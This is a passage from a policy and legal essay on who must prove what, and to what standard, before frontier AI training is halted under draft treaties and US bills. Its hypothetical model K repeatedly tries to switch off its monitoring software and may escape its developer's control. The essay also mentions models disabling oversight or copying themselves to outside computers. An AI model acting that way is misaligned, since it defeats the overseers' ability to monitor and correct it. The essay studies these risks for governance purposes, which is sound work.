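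Above the compute ceiling, inspectors would only have to establish how much compute the developer used, without proving anything about the particular model. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and that setting the ceiling too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and are prepared for the halt to last decades.

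MIRI has also written a draft treaty with the same limits and more detail about procedure. A government would report a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before it began. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, so the developer would benefit if the agency did nothing, although the agency could extend the period by giving notice. Once training was under way, the agency would need to meet only a low standard of proof to stop it. The agency could order a pause if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the developer couldn't resume until the agency deemed it safe.

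The American drafts are domestic bills, and most of them concern the release or use of models more than their training, but they still have to allocate the burden of proof. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

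Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to make this case to a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The draft is unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, found an empty findings section, blanks in place of some figures, and no sponsor or bill number.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, uses a very similar measure of harm. Its emergency power applies when there is a "catastrophic risk", which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or roughly the same amount of damage. Outside auditors would also certify developers against a standard tied to that risk. The proposed Great American AI Act takes a related approach, according to LawAI's commentary. Independent companies would regularly evaluate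 whether developers were doing enough to reduce their risks, and the American counterpart of the AI safety institutes would run the scheme. In such schemes, developers routinely have to satisfy an auditor, but the government still needs a reason to use its emergency power.

Three other proposals are less detailed or less advanced. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", according to a notice from Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had released only an outline by late November. The announcement from Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious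 and immediate danger". Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, after which the company could challenge the decision in court. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

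None of these American proposals was law in early December 2026.

| Text | Who must make the case, and to whom | What they must show | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty, "convinced" test (Scholefield and colleagues) | Developer, to the institutes | No unacceptable risk | No standard named |
| Conditional treaty, "determine" test (Scholefield and colleagues) | The institutes decide for themselves | Unacceptable risk | No standard named |
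| MIRI's 2025 agreement (Scher and colleagues), above 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors, to the coalition | Only the size of the training run | A flat ban, so no judgment about danger |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency decides for itself | "Worrisome" capabilities or behavior to pause; safety to resume | No standard named |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department, to a federal court | Imminent mass harm from one of three causes | The risk must be foreseeable; the court defers to nobody |
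| FRONTIER Act | Government, to use its emergency power | Mass casualties or about $1 billion in damage | A "risk" of such harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting other officials | Catastrophic harm | The system "could" cause it |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Government, to use its emergency power | "Serious and immediate danger" | Bill text still to come |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Government decides; the company can go to court | That the model is unsafe | No text published by mid-September |

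The phrases in the last column for the American bills describe the danger and don't set a standard of proof. "Could" and "risk" work as "may" does in American waste law, so if K's developer were American, Homeland Security could act against K almost at once under the Kill Switch Act's wording. The Commerce Department would struggle to stop K under Anthropic's draft, because K's developer would argue that a point of no return that might be 18 months away is not imminent, and the court might well agree.

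The Senate negotiators' plan differs from Anthropic's mainly in who has to go to court. An American company that challenges an agency's order usually has to show that the order was unlawful or unreasonable. If the negotiators kept to that practice, the government would win cases where the evidence was inconclusive, but it would lose them under Anthropic's draft.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

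Safety advocates attacked the draft as soon as it leaked, and much of their criticism concerned proof. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The two bills set nearly the same threshold of harm, but Hashim points to the draft's procedure for blocking a model as the weakness. The Commerce Department would have to present its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had reported, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

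The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft doesn't also tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. A judge who weighs only the harm of blocking a model will want more proof before doing so, whatever the official standard is. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make orders to block a model harder to get than they are under existing law.

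The evidence available to the Commerce Department might be thin as well. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would need no license, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that the government's only source of information from inside a company may be an evaluator the company chose.

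Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave a fuller reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said the company wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can when workplaces or chemicals pose urgent dangers. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to guard against its abuse. But he agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to.

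Cimino also said that the thresholds for deaths and damage came straight from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again. He promised to rewrite the wording that overrides state laws, but offered only to keep discussing the burden of proof.

Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplaces and chemicals because those dangers are ordinary in size, while a mistake about AI might be permanent. He also observes that American workplace law is tougher than Cimino's use of it suggests, since a court can order an employer to stop an imminently dangerous practice before the employer has had notice of the case. He wants the same for AI, with the government taking the model down first and the parties arguing afterward. He says the government already acts this way, citing its treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, but without a proper procedure and with some damage to relations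 with allies.

Cimino and Mowshowitz are partly arguing about different things, because who has to prove their case is a separate question from whether a model stays in use in the meantime. A government could carry the whole burden of persuasion and still have the power to suspend a model for a few weeks while it made its case. Cimino's worry about abuse is a reason to make the government prove its case eventually, but a much weaker reason to leave a possibly dangerous model running until then, unless suspensions are so harmful or so easy to renew that nobody can undo the damage in court.

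### "Cannot rule out"

Developers have sometimes accepted the opposite burden within their own companies. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, including better protection against theft of the model and closer controls on requests that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said that, unlike with previous models, it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 was capable enough to need these safeguards, though it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy at the time was to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold if the company couldn't show that the model was well short of it.

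OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, it classified the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Under this rule, doubt counts against the model, whereas under Anthropic's draft bill it counts in the model's favor. This looks inconsistent, and some of the difference may well be self-interest, since the company judges itself in one case and the government judges it in the other. But the consequences are also very different. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their systems, and being wrong cost them some money and annoyed some biologists whose legitimate questions went unanswered. A company can reasonably act on a mere possibility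 when a mistake does so little harm.

The "cannot rule out" rule would not transfer well to decisions about halting training. Before the audits, the body put the chance that K would escape control at 10%. A 10% chance has not been ruled out, so the rule would have halted K's training before the auditors had found anything wrong. It would probably also halt the training of every other model above the compute threshold. The strongest versions of the precautionary principle have the same problem.

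### A burden that moves

A treaty could shift the burden of proof from one party to the other. The authority would first have to prove a limited fact that it can observe, and the developer would then have to prove that the model was safe despite that fact. American courts use a similar arrangement in some employment cases. Once a worker shows a few suspicious facts, the employer must give an innocent explanation, although there the worker keeps the burden of persuasion throughout.

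The institutes would have to prove only that K had repeatedly tried to switch off its monitoring software, which nobody disputes. The burden would then pass to K's developer, which is best placed to show which networks K can reach and how quickly its operators can shut it down. The institutes wouldn't need to prove in advance that a catastrophe would happen, and developers whose models had done nothing alarming wouldn't need to prove that no loss of control was imminent.

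Who carries the burden depends largely on what is enough to shift it. MIRI's draft treaty refers to "worrisome" behavior, a term so broad that an agency could probably find an example in any capable model, which means that in practice the developer would carry the burden from the start. The treaty would do better to list specific behaviors, such as a model disabling oversight or copying itself to outside computers without permission. Developers would then have an incentive to train away the listed behaviors without removing whatever caused them, so the institutes would have to be able to add to the list and to test models in ways the developer hadn't seen.

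Even under a well-designed rule of this kind, the outcome in K's case still depends on the standard of proof. Once the burden has moved, K's developer must show that K is safe, and the body thinks there is a 60% chance that it is. That meets the preponderance-of-the-evidence standard but falls well short of clear and convincing proof.

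## Calculating the level of proof from the costs of error

Tradition is little help in choosing between a preponderance of the evidence and clear and convincing proof. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) complains that many legal textbooks give little or no reason for the usual standards, and suspects that 50% is popular largely because no other stopping place between 0% and 100% is obvious.

The alternative is to set the standard according to the harm each kind of mistake would do. Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court recommended this in 1970. He thought preponderance of the evidence was the right standard for a civil suit over money because a wrong verdict for the plaintiff is generally no more serious than a wrong verdict for the defendant. A halt to AI training needs its own calculation, because halting unnecessarily and failing to halt when necessary are unlikely to be equally serious.

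### The action threshold

The deciding body has to choose between halting K's training and letting it continue. On the short estimate, no later scheduled review would be soon enough, so waiting counts as continuing. The choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that the danger is real, meaning that the proposition about K is true.
- H is the cost of a halt, which people bear whether or not the danger is real.
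- L is the loss if people lose control.
- e is the probability that a halt prevents the loss if the danger is real. A halt might fail because a government doesn't enforce it, or because somebody else trains a similar model in secret.

Each combination of decision and fact has a cost.

| | The danger is real (probability p) | The danger is not real (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | H + (1 − e) × L | H |
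| Continue | L | 0 |

The expected cost of a decision is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. Continuing has an expected cost of p × L. Halting has an expected cost of H + p × (1 − e) × L, because the halt costs H in any case and the loss still happens if the danger is real and the halt fails. Halting is therefore cheaper when

H + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L.

Subtracting p × (1 − e) × L from both sides leaves H < p × e × L. In words, a halt is worth its cost if that cost is less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Dividing by e × L gives the action threshold:

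p > H / (e × L).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to L. If both were ten times larger, it would not change, so high stakes alone are not an argument for a low standard or a high one. Kaplow makes the same point about criminal trials, where high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions.

In the invented case, H is 1 and L is 100, so losing control would be a hundred times as bad as a halt. These figures keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of how bad either outcome would be in practice. The table shows the threshold for three values of e. It also shows the expected costs before the audits of K, when the body put the danger at 10%, and after them, when it put the danger at 40%.

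| Chance that a halt works (e) | Action threshold | Expected costs at 10% | Expected costs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Halt 1, continue 10 | Halt 1, continue 40 |
| 0.5 | 2% | Halt 6, continue 10 | Halt 21, continue 40 |
| 0.25 | 4% | Halt 8.5, continue 10 | Halt 31, continue 40 |

The less reliable the halt, the stronger the evidence has to be, because the halt would cause the same losses but give less protection. If e fell below 0.01, a halt would cause more loss than it could be expected to prevent, even if the danger were certain.

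On these numbers, the body should halt K's training whichever value of e is right. But it should also have halted training when the probability was 10%, before anyone had seen K do anything wrong. The audits can change the decision only if the threshold for halting lies between 10% and 40%, which means that e × L must be between 2.5 and 10 times H. With L at 100, the halt would have only a 2.5% to 10% chance of working. A treaty that waits for test results before acting makes sense only if its drafters think that the costs are closer together than in the invented case, or that a typical model above the compute threshold is much less dangerous than K seemed before its audits.

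### The same formula for trials

The American law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, notes for a philosophy of law course, gives the rule that a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. Multiplying top and bottom by Di gives Di / (Di + Dg), the harm of a wrongful conviction divided by the sum of the two harms.

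Ligertwood's 1976 Australian article *The Uncertainty of Proof* works through two cases. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury needs a probability of guilt above 10/11, or about 91%, to convict. This is very close to the figure judges give for reasonable doubt. If the two errors are equally bad, the probability only needs to be above 1/2, which is the preponderance standard.

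Substituting the costs of a halt into Kaplan's formula gives H / (e × L). A false alarm costs H. The cost of a missed warning is the net loss a declaration would have avoided, e × L − H, which is less than L because a declaration would have cost H and might have failed anyway. The two error costs add up to e × L, so the false alarm's share of the total is H / (e × L). In the invented case with e at 1, a false alarm costs 1 and a missed warning costs 99.

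The subtraction matters because Kaplan's critics, including the law professor Laurence Tribe, object that he counted the costs of mistaken verdicts but ignored differences in value between correct ones. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, defends him for criminal trials by arguing that punishing the guilty and acquitting the innocent are both perfectly just, so neither has a cost in justice. That defense would not work for a halt, since even a halt that averts disaster interrupts valuable work. Günther also gives a general formula that allows all four outcomes to have different values. With the costs from the table above, it gives H / (e × L) again.

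The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out what a treaty's drafters would be assuming about costs if they copied a legal standard. A preponderance standard is right only if a missed warning and a false alarm are equally bad. Clear and convincing evidence, at 75%, would be right if a false alarm were three times as bad as a missed warning, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, at 90%, if it were nine times as bad. It is hard to think of anyone who believes a false alarm about AI would be that much worse than a missed warning. Governments might still prefer a high standard because they distrust the body's estimates or fear that a rival will abuse the treaty, but they would have to defend it on those grounds.

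Not all lawyers accept that a preponderance means a probability above 50%. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that it should be understood as a ratio of probabilities, with no fixed threshold at 0.5. The difference could matter for K. Suppose the 60% chance that K is safe combines a 35% chance that a software fault caused its behavior and a 25% chance that the tests provoked it. Danger, at 40%, is then more likely than either harmless explanation alone, but less likely than the two combined. If the standard in a treaty is meant to be a probability above 50%, the text should include that number.

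### How far courts follow the formula

Criminal courts do not adjust the standard of proof to the costs of error in each case. Ligertwood describes a man on trial for one burglary after a long series of them. If he committed them all, acquitting him would be a disaster for the neighborhood. If he is innocent, a jury might think that convicting him would do little harm, since he has a bad record, no job and no family to support. Under Kaplan's formula, the jury could then convict on slight evidence. Judges don't allow this, because the jury's task is to establish what happened. An appeal court can also overturn a conviction that the evidence doesn't support.

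Australian judges have been more flexible in civil cases. In *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938), a divorce case about alleged adultery, Justice Dixon held that judges must consider how serious a finding's consequences would be when deciding whether the evidence is enough to support it. Ligertwood concludes that the costs of error may help a judge set the standard of proof in a civil case but do not affect how probable the facts are. This is also a good rule for the deciding body, which can treat L as a reason to act at a lower probability but not as a reason to raise the estimate of 40%.

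The burglary example is disturbing because a criminal court punishes someone for a past act. A halt concerns the future, and stopping K's training doesn't imply that its developer did anything wrong. Medicine is a closer comparison. Kaplow asks whether anyone would recommend surgery only when the patient is more than 50% likely to have the disease, regardless of the disease or the operation. Doctors weigh the benefit of treating the sick against the harm of treating the healthy. He considers the analogy fairly close for legal rules that regulate future conduct.

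Courts do something similar with preliminary injunctions, which are orders that apply until a trial can settle the case. In 1985 a small manufacturer of surgical staplers tried to drop its American distributor, which sued and obtained an injunction to keep the contract going. On appeal, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge in this position must "minimize the costs of being mistaken". The judge should grant the injunction if

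P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd,

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Harm to third parties goes on whichever side it belongs. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning should get the injunction if Hp is more than one and a half times Hd. K also stands at 40%, and in the invented case the comparison isn't close: 0.4 × 99 is 39.6, and 0.6 × 1 is 0.6.

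Posner had no such figures. Nobody had calculated the distributor's likely loss, and estimates of its unsold stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million. He reasoned that the loss was probably substantial, and that it was irreparable mainly because the insolvent manufacturer could not have paid damages later. The manufacturer was better protected, since the distributor had posted a $5 million bond to compensate it if the injunction proved wrong. Posner said the formula was an aid to analysis and "not offered as a new legal standard".

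Even so, other judges were wary of it. In a concurrence in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will was relieved that Posner's own court had reaffirmed the traditional test, and noted complaints that the new approach virtually abolished trial judges' customary discretion. Tribe had already argued in *Trial by Mathematics* in 1971 that people greatly exaggerate the usefulness of mathematical methods in legal proceedings, and that such methods conflict with other values even where they would improve accuracy. False precision is a danger for the deciding body too, but the body doesn't need to assign a numerical value to each outcome. For K, it only has to judge whether, if the danger is real, a halt can be expected to prevent a loss more than two and a half times as large as the loss it causes.

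The US Supreme Court set a stricter standard in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the leading American case on injunctions. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because, they said, it injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts held that plaintiffs with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court majority called that too lenient and held that plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without an injunction, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

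Under Posner's formula, a very large harm can make up for a low probability, while under *Winter* a plaintiff must meet each requirement separately. The Court gave no percentage for "likely". If it means more likely than not, a 40% danger fails the test however large L is, and K's training continues.

There are good reasons not to carry this test over to AI. The Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal, and the Court thought it relevant that this was not a new kind of activity with completely unknown effects. Training K is much closer to that kind of activity. The stricter test also made no difference to the result, since the Court said that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm the plaintiffs had shown. And the Court was less demanding about harm on the Navy's side, faulting the lower courts for calling the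 Navy's concerns speculative and deferring to senior officers' predictions of what the restrictions would do. A deciding body would be biased in the same way if it required the institutes to prove danger but accepted the developer's forecast of the harm a halt would do.

### Whether scientists can set the threshold

Under the conditional treaty, the AI safety institutes both estimate the danger and decide whether it is too great. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists can make that sort of decision as scientists.

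Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. They accept and reject hypotheses, and since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they must decide when it is strong enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how probable the scientists of the Manhattan Project had required it to be that the first atomic bomb test would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form. The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and Rudner's reasoning became known as the argument from inductive risk.

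Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses but should say how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions, each with its own costs of error, so whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the decision. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children.

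Rudner had tried to answer this argument in advance by saying that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. This reply is weak because a gambler can offer odds on a horse without first accepting a theory about what the right odds are, and a scientist can have a degree of confidence in the same way.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they pick a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her examples come from research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals develop cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how large a difference between the dosed and undosed groups counts as an effect. A strict cutoff produces fewer false positives and more false negatives,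 and a lax one does the reverse. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both. People who later use the results to make policy may never learn that scientists made these choices, so they can't correct for them.

If K once stopped a monitoring program while clearing memory for another task, its auditors would likewise have to choose whether to record an attempt to escape oversight or an ordinary fault. Auditors who feared missed warnings more than false alarms would record more attempts, and the body's 40% figure would already reflect that preference.

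The risk researcher Brian MacGillivray rejects the argument as applied to risk assessment. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) concede that his criticisms succeed against some versions of it, but maintain that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Dressel questions whether the argument defeats value-free science in principle, as its supporters have hoped. The deciding body doesn't need to settle the question of principle, because its auditors would be working to a deadline with imperfect tests.

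Jeffrey and Douglas are each right about a different part of the job. The institutes' expertise doesn't equip them to judge how many months of delayed medical research are worth a one-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The governments that sign the treaty should decide that and write the threshold into it. The institutes should estimate p, and probably e, and publish the doubtful classifications with the estimate, so that others can see how much the 40% would change if the auditors had decided them differently.

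Separating the estimate from the decision would also solve a problem with the word "declaration". Günther criticises other theories of legal proof because they can require a judge to find someone guilty while thinking them probably innocent. Similarly, a body that declared loss of control imminent at a probability of 1% would be announcing something it thought 99% likely to be false. Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that choosing an action is different from accepting the hypothesis that would justify it. If the action threshold is below 50%, the declaration should state that the probability of imminent loss of control exceeds the treaty's limit, which the body can sincerely believe.

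### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The threshold falls as L rises. If L were 10,000 instead of 100, with H and e still at 1, the body should halt training at a probability of one in 10,000, or at one in a million if L were a million. Someone who counts human extinction as the loss of all future generations could easily arrive at numbers like these. If L is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify a halt.

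Jeffrey recognised the pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. He also found it in Plato, where Socrates defends the search for knowledge partly by saying that people will be better for having tried. Using invented values, Jeffrey calculated that if knowledge is worth enough, the search is rational even when the chance of success is one in a thousand.

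For a conditional treaty, this problem is practical as well as philosophical. No current test could show that the risk from a capable model is below one in a million. If that were the threshold, every capable model would fail whatever its audit found, and the treaty would amount to a ban.

Putting a ceiling on L, for example by counting only harm to people now alive, helps only a little. It prevents infinite values and the absurd results that follow from them. But a ceiling high enough to cover the death of everyone alive could still leave the threshold far below anything the institutes can measure, and people who care about future generations will think the ceiling arbitrary.

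The body might instead ignore any probability at or below some floor, such as one in 10,000. But small risks add up. A thousand training runs, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, carry a combined risk of about 9.5%, yet a body that examined them one at a time would allow them all. A floor is defensible if it applies to the total risk from all the training that the treaty covers in, say, a year, but not if it applies to each model separately.

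A stronger reply is that halting can also lead to disaster. A state outside the treaty might finish a less carefully built system while the signatories wait, or the halted research might have stopped a pandemic. Let q be the probability that a halt causes a loss as large as L that would not otherwise have happened. The expected cost of halting then rises by q × L, and the threshold becomes

p > (H/L + q) / e.

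As L grows, H/L shrinks toward zero but q does not. The table keeps H and e at 1 and sets q to half a percent, an invented figure used for illustration.

| L | Threshold if a halt cannot cause disaster | Threshold if q is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.5001% |

This reply works because the original argument let the losses on one side grow without limit while holding those on the other side fixed. Once both sides include catastrophes, the body has to compare their probabilities, and a bare suspicion of danger is no longer automatically enough. The reply still doesn't justify the preponderance standard. With L at 100 and e at 1, q would have to be 49% to raise the threshold to 50%. Opponents of a halt can also invent a value for q as easily as its supporters can invent one for p, so the body should ask both for evidence.

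A last reply, then, is to require some specific evidence of danger before the calculation begins. A body that thinks p could be anything from zero to 2% should still act on its average estimate. But when the threshold is very small, estimators can't tell one in a million from one in a thousand, and almost nobody who is asked about a frightening possibility will answer "one in ten million". If the treaty required an observed event first, such as a model disabling its monitoring, the answers would at least depend on something that had happened. However, the body would miss a danger that gave no visible sign. In practice, this requirement and the comparison of catastrophes on both sides are the two replies worth writing into a treaty.

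None of this helps K's developer much. A 40% danger is forty times the threshold in the invented case, and it is not a tiny probability. To keep training, the developer would have to argue that a halt would cost far more, or achieve far less, than the body assumes.

### How a standard changes behavior

This section has so far treated H, e and p as fixed facts that the body estimates and then acts on. But developers would know the standard in advance and plan around it. Kaplow's main complaint about the usual way of thinking about proof is that it starts when the case is already in front of the judge. A lower standard of proof makes people more likely to be held liable, rightly or by mistake, so it deters harmless and useful acts as well as harmful ones. Kaplow calls the loss of harmless and useful acts chilling, and gives the example of doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of being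 sued. He argues that, because people react to the standard in these ways, a stricter one can in plausible circumstances lead to more mistaken convictions.

The best standard may also depend on how cases reach the decision-maker. Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2012) finds important differences between monitoring (officials watch for harmful acts), investigation (a known harmful act prompts an inquiry) and auditing (officials examine a random selection). The conditional treaty resembles auditing, except that the institutes would examine every model above the compute threshold. If the treaty also required developers to report escapes, some cases would begin more like investigations, and a single level of proof might not suit both kinds.

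At best, a 1% standard would deter companies from training dangerous models. It could also do harm in at least two ways. Companies might abandon harmless projects because they expected the body to halt them, and that lost work should be counted against the standard even though no halt took place. They might also move training to countries outside the treaty, or split it up to stay below the compute threshold, which would make a halt less likely to prevent loss of control.

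With the invented figures, if evasion cut e from 1 to 0.25, the threshold would rise from 1% to 4%. If chilling raised the effective cost of a halt from 1 to 5, with e still at 1, the threshold would rise to 5%. Together they would raise it to 20%, and the audits would matter again, because the body would let K's training continue on the original 10% estimate but halt it at 40%. But a treaty with a 20% standard would cause less evasion and less chilling than one with a 1% standard, so H would fall, e would rise, and the threshold calculated from them would drop again. Drafters therefore have to estimate how developers would behave under each standard they are considering and compare the total costs, rather than just put today's values into the formula.

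Developers' reactions to the standard would also affect p. Under a 1% standard, a developer that could cut the risk from 40% to 10% by improving its safeguards would gain nothing, because the body would halt its training either way. Under a 20% standard, the same improvement would let it continue training.

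## Estimating the cost of a false alarm and of a missed warning

The 1% threshold in the invented case rests on two assumed costs, 1 for a halt and 100 for losing control. The drafters of a real treaty would have to estimate both, and their estimates would depend heavily on what they counted, including whose lives.

### What a needless halt costs

Suppose K is harmless and the body halts its training anyway. People keep the models they already have and lose only the improvements that K and its successors would have brought during the halt. That loss is close to nothing in the first week and grows the longer the halt lasts. Withdrawing existing models, by contrast, would interrupt everything people now do with AI.

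Half a year of AI improvement can still be worth a lot. In early December 2026, the LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a whole year. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. AI may deserve less of the credit for this finding, because CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes a biologist who called it essentially the same as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. A halt ordered that spring might have postponed many of the 32 mathematical results, though by December it would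 have been too late to affect them or the enzyme finding.

Delayed medicine is potentially the largest cost. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could prevent most of those deaths, each month of delay might lead to about 5 million deaths. But a month's halt to K's training would cause that many deaths only if K's successors led straight to superintelligence and the halt delayed treatments for patients by a full month. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then be distributed worldwide.

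The economic loss depends on how much faster AI would make the economy grow. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes for the sake of argument that advanced AI could raise growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. If a needless halt delayed the rise from 2% to 10% growth by one year, incomes would be about 7% lower from then on than without the halt, unless the economy caught up afterward.

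AI development might catch up too fast after a halt. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the halt, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. If the compute they could afford doubled every year, a two-year halt would end with a fourfold jump, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from the models in between. Bostrom lists this "overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire. He also warns that work could move to less cooperative states or into covert programs, and that an exemption for national security would push it toward the military. States outside the treaty would gain on its members whether or not K was dangerous, but after a false alarm the members would have lost ground without averting any danger.

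A temporary halt can also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to go in but keeps putting it off because the water is cold. Officials who are neither old nor ill have little personal reason to hurry, and their successors may feel the same. He thinks an international body with wide discretion over timing is especially likely to keep extending a halt, because no competitor would pressure it to resume. Governments that had stopped valuable work for nothing might also ignore the next declaration.

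A needless halt would still have some benefit. Researchers would have time to study K, and some of what they learned about overseeing it would probably apply to its successors.

### What a missed warning costs

If K is dangerous and the body does nothing, the cost depends on whether people can recover. In a bounded loss of control, the cost would include the deaths, the damage and the expense of regaining control. Covid-19 gives a rough idea of the scale. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the pandemic killed more than 7 million people, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit its spread. A society can survive a loss of that size and rebuild. Governments would probably also halt training after such a disaster, hastily and on harsher terms than the treaty's, so the cost of a missed warning may well include the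 cost of a halt.

If people permanently lose control of K, they can no longer rely on it for the cures and other benefits that made them reluctant to halt. Supporters of continuing should therefore count those benefits only in the 60% of cases where K is safe.

The outcome could also be worse than everyone's death. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that large numbers of people could end up in permanent servitude, perhaps to the few humans whom the AI did obey. Servitude to those humans falls outside the declaration, because the AI would still be under somebody's control. But AI systems could also keep people alive in conditions worse than death without any human wanting it, and an estimate of L that treats extinction as the worst case leaves this out.

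### The value of keeping the choice open

Most costs of a false alarm are delays, while a missed warning can do permanent harm. Being able to reverse a decision has a value of its own, which *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) identified in decisions about developing wild land. A government that preserves a valley can still build on it later, but one that floods it can't undo the decision if it learns that people valued what was there. Preservation is therefore worth more than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, as long as someone may learn something useful in the meantime. The OECD defines this extra value, called "quasi-option value", as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

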